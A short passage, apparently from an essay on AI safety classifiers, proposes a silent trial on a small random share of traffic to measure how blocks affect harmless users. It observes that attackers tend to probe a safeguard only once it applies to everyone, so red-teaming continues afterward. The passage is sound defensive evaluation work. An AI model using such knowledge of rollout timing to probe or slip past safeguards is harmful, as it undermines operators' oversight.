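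An operator can fill part of this gap by letting the classifier act on a small, random share of traffic and comparing those users with the rest. This would show how many harmless users abandon their work after a block and how many complain. It would show less about attackers, who may not notice a safeguard that affects one account in a hundred. Many will start testing it only when it applies to everyone, so the red team has to keep working after the silent trial ends.
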